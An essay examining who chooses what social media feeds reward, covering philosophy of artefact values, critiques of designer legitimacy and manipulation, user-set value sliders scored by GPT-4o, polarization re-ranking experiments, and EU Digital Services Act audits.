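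In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 people who work on AI and a representative sample of 743 Americans about values such as privacy, safety and fairness. The practitioners considered these values less important overall than the public did and ranked them differently. Women and Black respondents considered them more important than other respondents did.

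That last result is compatible with the programmer experiment, in which women's code was no less biased than men's, if background affects what people think a system should do more than it affects how well they predict. In a feed, this effect of background would show up in the weights, which the experiment didn't cover. It would be the strongest reason to expect a different group of designers to produce a different feed, if they had the authority to set the weights.

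The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56 per cent of 1,013 experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of 5,410 adults in the general public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected a positive effect. Similar shares of experts (57 per cent) and the public (55 per cent) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

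Pew drew its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so many of them have never worked on a consumer app. Optimism is also a forecast rather than a value, and two people who both want children to sleep well can disagree about whether AI will help. Neither survey included a question as specific as whether a comment should count for more than a finished video, or how many daily users a company should be willing to lose to make the rest more satisfied.

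### The few who approve the metrics

Programmers are mostly male and well paid, and they may well share an outlook, but "a narrow group of designers" describes them poorly. There are more than two million in the United States alone, and most of those in the Bay Area survey would build what they were told to build. Their politics also don't reliably end up in the product. Twitter's feed amplified the right even though its chief executive described the company as left-leaning.

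The phrase fits founders and senior executives much better. Zuckerberg decided how far Facebook would extend its fix for reshares, and Luis von Ahn reviews every experiment at Duolingo. Executives are few, rich and mostly male, but not always young. Zuckerberg was 33 when Facebook introduced its 2018 formula, while Musk was 51 when he bought Twitter. They are also responsible for the company's growth in a way that programmers aren't. The surveys covered developers and AI experts, so the evidence about executives' values comes mostly from what they did when growth conflicted with something else of value. Those choices could reflect their convictions or the demands of the job, and the evidence can't separate the two.

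Product managers work between the two groups, and the workforce statistics and surveys contain little information about them. They may have more influence than their rank suggests, because an executive who approves a metric rarely sees the alternatives a product manager discarded.

Programmers have more influence when they act together. Miklian and Hoelscher mention the Google employees who protested in 2018 against the company's work on a Pentagon AI contract, which Google then chose not to renew.

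## When it is wrong for a few people to decide what an app rewards

A few executives approve what most large apps reward, but that isn't wrong in itself. Chefs choose menus and editors choose front pages for strangers, and hardly anyone feels wronged. A critic therefore has to explain how apps differ. Some philosophers would reject the criticism even before that step, because they think designed things can't carry values at all.

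### Whether a weight can carry a value

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in his 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. If artefacts carried values in any interesting sense, we could find those values by examining the artefacts. We can't find them, so artefacts don't carry values in that sense. Pitt imagines looking for racism in the plans for one of Robert Moses's bridges. The plans give the clearance under the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in them shows that one number reflects prejudice and the other engineering. He also asks whose values a university's football stadium would carry, since the president sees prestige in it and the players see a step towards a professional career.

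Someone reading X's published weights is in much the same position. They can see that a reply between people who follow each other has a weight of 20, but not the motive for it. But Pitt's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates people to act, because only people can endorse anything. Miller defines a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A weight fits this definition almost literally, because it ranks some reactions above others.

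The weights show what X favours but not why. Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value if it has features that serve the value and could not reasonably be justified in any other way. The thousandfold multiplier that engineers reportedly applied to Elon Musk's posts would probably pass this test. A high weight on replies would not, because replies also bring people back to the site. But Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so a design that fails it may still embody the value.

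Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two other philosophers of technology, say an artefact embodies a value only if people designed it for that value and using it properly furthers the value. Their example is a sea dike, which people build for safety and which does keep them safe. Facebook said it had designed its 2018 formula for meaningful interaction, but its own researchers found that the formula rewarded anger. To the extent that they were right, the formula embodied neither value, because it didn't further meaningful interaction and nobody had designed it to promote anger.

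Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, avoids this result by leaving out designers' intentions and looking at which actions an artefact makes more likely. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, considers intentions but also counts functions that nobody intended. For example, a totem pole may survive partly because it strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, even if no member of the tribe knows this. By the same reasoning, if a company keeps a red badge because an A/B test showed that it gets people to open the app, then that is the badge's function, whatever its designer intended.

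Researchers can discover such functions, so Heyndels rejects Pitt's claim that we can't find values in artefacts. Discovering them may take training, since most people couldn't tell from Twitter's code whether it boosted its owner's posts, but a programmer might. Historians can also investigate what a designer intended, which is how Joerges came to dispute the story about Moses.

Both sides of this dispute hold people responsible rather than objects, so the dispute matters less than it seems. Even if Pitt is right that a weight contains no value, somebody chose that weight, and we can still ask whether they should have chosen it.

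### Intended, foreseen and overlooked effects

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) has better examples than the bridges. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. After three years he abandoned the machines, having destroyed the union. The purpose of the design was to harm those workers, whereas Winner blames long-standing neglect for most of the buses, buildings and pavements that disabled people couldn't use.

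The mechanical tomato harvester is harder to classify. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by $5 to $7 a ton, but only large growers could afford its price of more than $50,000. The number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the end of the 1970s. Nobody had plotted this, and Winner attributes it to decades of agricultural research that tended to favour big farms, so that each improvement was likely to help the same people.

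Apps have produced effects of all these kinds. Twitter intended its paying subscribers to get more reach when it multiplied their scores. TikTok's staff foresaw and accepted some risk when they withheld a safeguard from 15 million people. Duolingo probably overlooked the learner who lost a streak near the International Date Line. Heyndels argues that people are sometimes to blame for their ignorance, and that those who create new technology for large numbers of users have a particular duty to find out what harm it might do.

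An unforeseen effect can also become an accepted one. Facebook may not have foreseen in January 2018 that its formula would reward angry comments, but its researchers were reporting this by November. By keeping the formula after that, the company accepted the effect. When we judge an app that has been running for years, when its makers learned of a harm may matter more than what they intended at launch.

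### Three separate complaints

Critics of a narrow group of designers often run three complaints together. The complaint about legitimacy is that the designers have no right to decide:

1. What a large app rewards steers many people in matters they care about.
2. Whoever steers people in this way owes them either a say or an easy way out.
3. The largest apps give their users neither.
4. So the people who choose the rewards lack the authority to do so, even if they choose well.

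Brown supports the first step by pointing out that attention is limited, so controlling what people see is a form of social power. The second step is the weakest. A chef doesn't need a vote to set a menu, so the case for a vote on what an app rewards has to rest on how many people the app steers and how hard it is to avoid.

The complaint about knowledge would remain even if everyone accepted the designers' authority:

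1. To reward the right things, designers need to know how users live and how the rewards affect them.
2. People who live similar lives tend to overlook the same things.
3. Designers live similar lives, and their research doesn't make up for it.
4. So their choices will fail some users, and they are at fault if they could have found out.

The third complaint, about autonomy, doesn't depend on who the designers are:

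1. It is wrong to influence people covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions.
2. Some apps use rewards that work in this way.
3. So it is wrong to use those rewards, whoever chose them and however good the aim.

Its first premise comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, who call this kind of influence manipulation when someone exerts it through information technology. It can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy the deeper harm. Someone who persuades you gives you reasons, and someone who threatens you leaves you only one acceptable option. In both cases you know what is happening and make the decision yourself. A manipulator bypasses your judgment, so afterwards you may not understand why you acted as you did.

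Brown repeats one of their examples, a leaked Facebook strategy document about working out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser who used this information to sell a teenager something when she felt this way would be manipulating her. When the document leaked in 2017, Facebook said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state.

Most app rewards fit the definition of manipulation less neatly. A streak exploits loss aversion, but users can see the counter, and Duolingo explains on its blog why it works. Many learners would keep protecting their streaks after reading the explanation. Ranking by viewing time is more covert, because a user who pauses over a sad video doesn't know that pausing makes the app more likely to show her another. But this can happen without anyone intending to target her sadness. The case for calling it manipulation is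 much stronger once a company knows about the pattern and keeps it because it increases use. Critics therefore have to show that each feature is manipulative, one at a time.

### What the replies answer

Defenders of the designers can reply that a value isn't wrong because of who holds it. For example, *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming* (Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum, 2005) describes RAPUNSEL, an online game that teaches middle-school girls to program. Players write code to make their characters dance. The designers wanted to reward cooperation, so a player gets several points each time someone looks at her code and many more when someone borrows it. It would be odd to condemn these rules because a small team of academics and engineers wrote them.

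This reply is correct, but it only refutes the crude argument that a reward must be bad because young men in San Francisco chose it. RAPUNSEL avoids the other complaints for different reasons. A girl who dislikes the game can easily stop playing, which largely answers the complaint about legitimacy. The team also worked with girls of that age as "design partners" and tested prototypes, so it didn't rely on its own idea of what they would enjoy. Nothing about the scoring system is covert. Flanagan and her co-authors list the designers' own backgrounds and beliefs as one source of a game's values, alongside the project's aims, the players and the problems that come up during design. They treat the designers' influence as something for a team to notice and check, not as a fault.

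Another reply is that users can leave. This answers the complaint about legitimacy when there are good alternatives, as there are for language courses and step counters. It is much less convincing when the user's friends would stay on the app. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59. But the students would have paid about $28 for their fellow students and themselves to all give it up together. Many of them were using an app they would have preferred nobody to use, so we can't take their staying as consent to what it rewards.

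Being able to leave is an even weaker answer to the other two complaints. If a feature works by bypassing people's judgment, their continued use of it isn't evidence that they approve. Users whose needs the designers overlooked may leave, but then the company's tests no longer include them.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the best-known case that some default is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and whatever comes first will sell better, so the manager influences customers whether she wants to or not. A feed likewise has to put some post on top. The autonomy complaint therefore fails if it condemns all steering. But this doesn't justify streaks or red badges, because an app can work well without them.

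Thaler and Sunstein also say that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment, and that whoever uses it should be willing to defend it in public. Snap would have had trouble publicly defending streaks in the terms its staff used internally. Somebody has to choose a default, but that doesn't settle who can legitimately choose it.

The last reply is that a diverse team with the same revenue target might ship the same product. This is probably right about trade-offs, but less so about blind spots such as Apple's early neglect of periods. Even a perfectly representative team, though, would overlook a good deal. Suppose one person in 100 uses a wheelchair. The chance that a team of eight people, picked at random from the whole population, includes no wheelchair user is:

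$$0.99^8 \approx 0.92$$

So more than nine in ten such teams would have nobody to point out that a prompt to stand makes no sense for some wearers. For a group that makes up half the population, only 0.4 per cent of teams would have no member from it. Hiring can therefore do a lot to fix the omission of periods but little to fix the omission of wheelchairs, which takes research with wheelchair users. A uniform team can do that research too, so the complaint about designers' knowledge is about whether they did it.

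Hiring a more diverse staff wouldn't resolve the complaint about legitimacy either. Employees answer to the company, so a nurse in Ohio doesn't gain a say in her feed when Meta hires someone like her. It also wouldn't resolve the complaint about autonomy, because a diverse team can manipulate people just as well as a uniform one.

### The state

One alternative to letting designers decide alone is to give the state a large role, as China has done. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, took effect on 1 March 2022. They require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values, spread "positive energy" and prominently display content that fits these values, such as on home pages and in lists of trending searches.

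Critics of Western apps would welcome many of the other rules. The rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they encourage platforms to break up runs of similar items. Platforms must give users an easy way to switch off personalised recommendations, and those that use algorithms to assign work, such as food-delivery apps, must protect workers' pay and rest.

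A law has the great advantage of binding every company at once, so an executive who would like to drop an addictive feature needn't fear losing users to a rival that keeps it. Changing the design team can't remove that competitive pressure. But in China the Communist Party ultimately decides what counts as mainstream, and users can't vote it out or easily move to an app it doesn't control. The complaint about legitimacy therefore applies to the party at least as strongly as to Meta.

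An elected government has more right to decide, though it too might favour opinions that suit it. That danger comes mainly from rules about what apps should promote. A parliament could copy China's ban on algorithms that cause addiction without copying its clause on mainstream values, although someone would still have to define addiction.

### Professional editors

Editors at Swedish Radio, a public broadcaster, rate each story for its news value, how long it will stay relevant and how well it meets the broadcaster's own standards, such as reporting from the scene. Software then uses these ratings to rank the stories in the broadcaster's news app. The arithmetic resembles that of a social media feed, but the inputs are editors' opinions about the story instead of predictions about the reader.

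This means the ranking doesn't have to depend on engagement, so a dull but important report can come first. The editors also work under a public mandate and professional rules that outsiders can read and hold them to. But they are still a small group with similar training and may share blind spots. Broadcasters can reduce this problem by asking the public. The BBC ran a large research project on what its users value, and Stray and colleagues drew on it for their list of values for recommender systems.

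Editors can't rate everything, either. A newsroom may publish a few hundred stories a day, but a social network has to rank millions of posts, so editors there could at most write the criteria for software to apply.

### A citizens' panel

Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88 per cent of them wanted to keep the voting system. Facebook had a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1 per cent, and the company abolished the votes.

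A panel chosen by lot avoids the problem of turnout. If 500 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question, the result will usually be within about 4 percentage points of what everyone would have said, as long as the people who accept the invitation resemble those who decline. The members can also hear evidence and discuss it before they answer. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality.

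A randomly chosen panel has a better claim to speak for users than experts do. When Stray and colleagues compiled their list of values, they consulted about 40 people from member organisations of Partnership on AI. These experts knew the trade-offs well, but users had not chosen them. A random panel will also include shift workers, pensioners and, if it has thousands of members, wheelchair users.

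The company usually keeps control of these panels. Meta picked the topic of the 2022 forum and didn't have to follow its advice. Panels are also too slow to set individual weights, which X sometimes changes several times in a few months. They are better suited to questions that stay the same for years, such as how many daily users a company should be prepared to lose so that teenagers get more sleep. Engineers could then tune the weights to fit the answer.

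### Individual users

Letting people choose is the most direct answer to the complaints about legitimacy and autonomy. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, users can already pick from feeds that other people have built. No panel or ministry has to decide what is good for everyone, and someone who wants to see only recipes can do so.

The usual objection to giving users more control is that few people change their settings. Brown replies that this evidence covers only today's controls, and that people might make more use of better ones. Those controls would have to work, not just please people, since Stray and colleagues note that people can feel more satisfied when given a control that does nothing. Users' choices also can't settle everything, because feeds affect people who don't use them. A musician's income may depend on what the app recommends to other people, and a false rumour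 can hurt someone who has never opened the app.

Users may also lose something if a feed follows only their stated wishes. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She probably would not have asked for these, so such a feed might never have prompted her to question her sexuality. Brown proposes that the software tell users what it has noticed about them and ask whether they want more of it. But a new user needs a feed before she has answered any questions, so someone else still has to choose what she sees first.

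## Feeds re-ranked by values that users choose

Social media users usually have no direct way to ask for more kindness or less boasting in their feeds. They can mute a word or press "not interested", but those controls only deal with single topics and posts. Researchers have built browser extensions that let people adjust settings for values such as caring, tradition and wealth, then reorder their X feeds to match. Experiments with these extensions come close to directly testing whether users would choose differently from the companies. The extensions also leave new choices to the small group who write the list of values and build the software that looks for them in posts.

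The order of posts affects which ones people choose to read, even when none are removed. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth lowered the odds that people picked it to read by about 40 per cent, although few gave its position as a reason.

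### From sliders to a ranking

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The current version of the theory arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

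GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads each post's text, images and link descriptions. It rates how strongly the post expresses each of the 19 values, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1, for much less of it, and 1, for much more. The software then calculates:

$$\text{score} = \text{sum of } (\text{user's weight} \times \text{strength of the value in the post})$$

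This score has the same form as a platform's ranking score, but its ratings describe the post instead of predicting what the user will do, and the user sets the weights. In this invented example with three of the values, Ana sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and pleasure to 0.25. Ben sets them to 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
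| Neighbours cook for a family after a fire | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Dog goes down a slide | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Runner celebrates her first marathon | 0 | 6 | 3 | −2.25 | 7.5 |

Ana and Ben see the same three posts in opposite orders. When posts have equal scores, the software keeps them in X's order, so someone who leaves every slider at zero gets X's ranking unchanged.

### Whether people recognise the feed they asked for

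In March 2025, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Software collected roughly 270 posts at a time from each person's For You feed on X and made two feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1 per cent of the time. They did well with caring (89.7 per cent) but no better than chance (47.1 per cent) with "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

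In July, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider picked out their own feed in 72.6 per cent of trials, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved several. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. If a person truly recognises her feed in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest, then:

$$k = 2 \times \text{share correct} - 1$$

By this rough measure, people could tell which feed was theirs in about 45 per cent of trials when they had adjusted one value, but in only 23 per cent when they had adjusted several.

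The feeds did differ, though. For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their ranking and X's was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. That means about 53 per cent of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes further than the evidence, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. The experiments measured whether people recognised the new feed, not whether they preferred it.

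Users' slider settings suggest that they want a less self-centred feed than the one X gives them. In X's feed, values focused on the individual were much stronger than values focused on society, and pleasure and novelty were the strongest of all. Re-ranking the feed by users' settings raised values concerned with other people's welfare by 4.47 points on the researchers' index of strength, but values such as wealth and power by only 1.27.

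X's algorithm may not have made the feed self-centred. People may simply post a lot about pleasure and novelty, and the researchers didn't rule this out by comparing the feed with a chronological one. GPT-4o's ratings were also less accurate than a typical person's for three values, including pleasure and novelty.

### A library of 78 values

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers users a much longer list of values. It combines six existing lists, including two by the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Abraham Maslow, one from a study of Reddit communities, and the 2022 list of values for recommender systems by Stray and colleagues. The 2022 list came partly from a workshop whose participants were almost all based in the United States. Platform employees helped to write it, so *Alexandria* includes some of the industry's ideas about values.

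The six lists contained 145 values. Two of the researchers removed those that software couldn't judge from a single post or that depended too much on personal taste, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, leaving 78. They dropped "diversity of content" because it describes a whole feed. A user can therefore ask for more humour but not for more variety, which the European Commission found lacking in TikTok's feed.

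In an experiment with 257 Americans, 44 people had the full library and the rest had only one of the six lists. Everyone had ten minutes to adjust the settings and look at the results. People with the full library changed almost half of the 78 values on average. They often raised knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and lowered spam, collectivism and adherence to norms.

The length of the list affected what people seemed to care about. People offered a short list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those offered the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice used narrower values instead, such as compassion or tolerance. If so, a company could truthfully report that its users care a lot about equality or hardly at all, depending on how many sliders it offered.

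The researchers acknowledge that the starting screen may also have influenced people's choices, at least in a short experiment. It showed five values, including knowledge, which people adjusted most often, and collectivism, which was among those they most often lowered.

A longer list helps people say what they want. When the researchers asked people with short lists which values were missing, about two-thirds of the answers had a counterpart in the full library. Others, such as "queerness" and building up great wealth, were missing from the full library too.

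### Who made the list and the scorer

Schwartz developed his original ten values from a questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, which gives his list a broader base than most. But Jahanbakhsh's team, with advice from a cultural psychologist, renamed some values to make them easier to understand. "Dominance" became "power", and "interpersonal conformity" became "respect". Many people would probably raise a slider labelled "respect" but not one labelled "conformity".

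The team argues that the list covers the main conflicts between values, is short enough for a set of sliders and has held up in many studies. They don't claim it is the only valid list, and they suggest that communities could supply their own.

The scoring model is harder to defend, because people disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X. Everyone who rated a post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The table shows how well one person's ratings matched other ratings of the same post. A score of 1 would mean that both put the 19 values in the same order.

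| Compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These figures are all low, partly because most posts express few values, so a small difference in one rating can change the order a lot. Jahanbakhsh's team tested their version of the scorer on many of the same posts and got a more favourable result. Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, while a typical person's differed by 1.07. The two results can both be true, because a scorer that always gave ratings close to the average would make small errors but wouldn't identify which values a particular post expressed most.

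Errors on single posts also partly cancel out over a feed of 20. This may be why people often recognised a feed ranked by caring, even though caring was one of the values they disagreed about most. Epstein and colleagues adjusted the scorer to each individual by asking 25 extra questions about sample posts. This gave the best results, but few people are likely to answer that many questions before they open an app.

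GPT-4o may also favour Western ideas of what a value looks like. Jahanbakhsh's team acknowledge this and say it is hard to check without a correct answer to compare with. All the participants so far were in the United States, so testing the sliders in other countries would help. Michael Bernstein and Tiziano Piccardi co-authored both slider systems and the study of the scorer, so these papers don't confirm one another independently. Outside teams could repeat the work.

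### What a post expresses and what it does to readers

A post can express a value without helping its reader. A furious demand for equality may score 6 for equality but leave the reader angry and no better informed. A stranger's post about a promotion may express achievement but make her feel like a failure. If a large platform ranked posts this way, authors would also learn to raise their scores, perhaps by adding a few caring words to an advertisement.

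In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured how posts affected 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. A browser extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

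Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some had feeds with hostile posts pushed far down, others had feeds with extra hostile posts inserted at random positions, and control groups kept the normal feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
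|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth are small and uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers compare the size of the effect to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. A survey after the experiment no longer found the changes in anger and sadness.

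Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement, but that doesn't rule one out. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of what they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. If the difference is real, it is a drop of about a sixth, which a company that protects its engagement figures would notice.

The researchers, not the participants, decided which attitudes to rank lower, using a list from earlier work on threats to democracy. The experiment shows that ranking by values can change how people feel, but not that users would ask for such a ranking.

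### Five rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a field experiment with 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Experts and the researchers, not the users, again chose the values. Three of the five rankings came from a competition, and the team selected the other two, which Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund.

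One ranking raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another also lowered posts with insults and outrage. A third added posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth added posts likely to interest both groups. The last added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. If the index follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would be less hostile than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8 per cent of the time. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. This is not directly comparable with Piccardi's 2.11 degrees, because the gap shrank partly through people cooling towards their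 own party.

The researchers tested ten main outcomes. Even if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. However, all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and the earlier experiment on X makes a real effect more plausible. Support for political violence, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

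The effect on use depended on the platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. At least on X, then, a company could choose a ranking for its social benefits without reducing the time people spent there.

But users reported slightly worse experiences. Adding news reduced hostility the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, and lowered the user experience score by 0.068. In a blog post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", or that the rankings needed more testing with users. If the first explanation is right, people who set their own sliders might turn down the posts that improve their feelings towards their opponents.

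The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and authors had no reason to change their posts to suit a few thousand volunteers. Politicians might write more constructively if that brought them more readers, though they might also learn to sound constructive without being so.

### Whether people would use the controls

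People in these experiments used the sliders a lot, but the researchers had paid them to do so. A paid ten-minute session can show that people understand a control, but not that they will return to it in everyday use. Both slider teams say they need longer studies. Kolluri's team ask whether people would drift back to ranking by engagement, which would support the platforms' claim that users prefer it.

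Recruitment for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives a rough idea of how hard it is to get people to change their feeds. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that for every 300 people who qualified and said they were interested, only about 60 installed the project's extension and 30 kept it and finished the first survey, even though each participant earned $10 to $15. This is weak evidence about whether people would use sliders, because some may have worried about privacy, the extension gave them no control over their feeds, and sliders built into an app would need no installation.

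Interviews with 12 people who tried the 78-value library suggest that some would welcome such controls. Several were tired of buttons like "not interested" because the unwanted topics came back. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library to a shorter list. But one person in the other team's study complained of "too many options to choose from".

If as few people adjust the sliders as adjust today's settings, nearly everyone will get the default weights. A platform could instead ask new users a few questions, but the library's starting screen shows that the choice of questions can affect the answers.

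GreenEarth, a project by members of the Challenge team, is the clearest step towards adoption. It aims to bring feeds of this kind to Bluesky and related apps. Users will be able to choose a feed or make their own, but they will still have to look for a feed they want. The code is open source, so outsiders can inspect it.

### When one person's settings affect other people

A user who dislikes a minority can set tolerance and equality to −1, and the software will re-rank her feed accordingly. Milder choices could also have a cumulative effect. People with the full library gave tolerance an average weight of only 0.13, compared with 0.47 for "cheerful". Wanting a cheerful feed is fine, but society has a stake in how tolerant people are that it doesn't have in how cheerful their feeds are.

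Both slider teams warn that people could see only posts that match their values. Because values correlate with political views, this could also narrow the range of opinions they see. Milli's group found a similar problem in their audit of Twitter when they reordered posts by what users said they wanted. Kolluri's team reply that ranking by engagement already narrows feeds without giving users a way out, and they want designers to encourage people to see more varied posts.

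Jahanbakhsh's team propose a firmer limit, under which a user could raise or lower a value only as far as some percentile of what other people see, so that nobody could silence an opposing value completely. This would stop the most extreme settings, but somebody would have to choose the percentile. The limit would also depend on other users' settings, so if most users turned tolerance down, the lowest permitted level would fall too.

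## Auditing the values in a design

Whoever decides what a feed may reward, whether a company, a citizens' panel or a parliament, needs to know what the feed rewards now. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay outside firms to audit them every year. These audits check whether a platform obeys the Act, which is narrower than auditing its values. But the auditors can ask for documents and code that critics never see, so their reports give a good idea of how much an examiner with good access can find out.

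### What the Act requires

Audits under the Digital Services Act cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). Six of the Act's articles matter most for recommender systems.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language, along with any options users have to change them |
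| 34 | Assess the risks its design creates, for example to public health and civic debate, at least once a year |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data for studying the risks |

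Article 27 requires a platform to name its most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but the law firm Freshfields points out that the platform needn't list every parameter or disclose how it weights them. Suppose a company gives a comment 10 points, a finished view 1 and a survey answer 0. It could probably comply by writing that it considers comments and viewing, and that comments matter more because they show stronger interest. Users would not learn that a comment counts ten times as much as a finished view, or that their survey answers count for nothing. The weights X has published since August 2026 go well beyond what the Act requires.

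Profiling, in Article 38, means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. The European Data Protection Board (2025) says platforms should present the profiled and unprofiled feeds equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that campaigners had criticised Facebook and Instagram because the unprofiled option was "non-sticky", meaning it didn't stay selected. The auditor of both apps did not mention this as a problem.

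Articles 34 and 35 come closest to addressing values, because nobody can assess a risk to well-being without some idea of what well-being is. Under these articles, the platform assesses its own risks and chooses its own remedies, and the auditor then checks its work.

The public sees only part of the audit results. Under the Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), platforms must publish an audit report within three months of receiving it, but they may remove confidential passages if they give the European Commission the full version. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how platforms defined the Act's vaguer terms for their auditors. The Act requires platforms to give users "easily accessible" controls over their recommendations, but TikTok blacked out its definition of that term.

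### What the auditors could not verify

Nineteen services published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the audits.

In its audit of TikTok, KPMG had to check whether the controls TikTok offers change what people see. It determined that they did, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. But Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Checkbox* that KPMG lacked the evidence to judge every change TikTok had made to its recommender system, so it couldn't tell whether the controls had worked throughout the audit period. Both statements can be true, because a control may work on the day an auditor tries it and stop working a month later, after TikTok has updated the software. The Commission later found that TikTok's "not interested" button loses its effect after a while, which a single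 check would miss.

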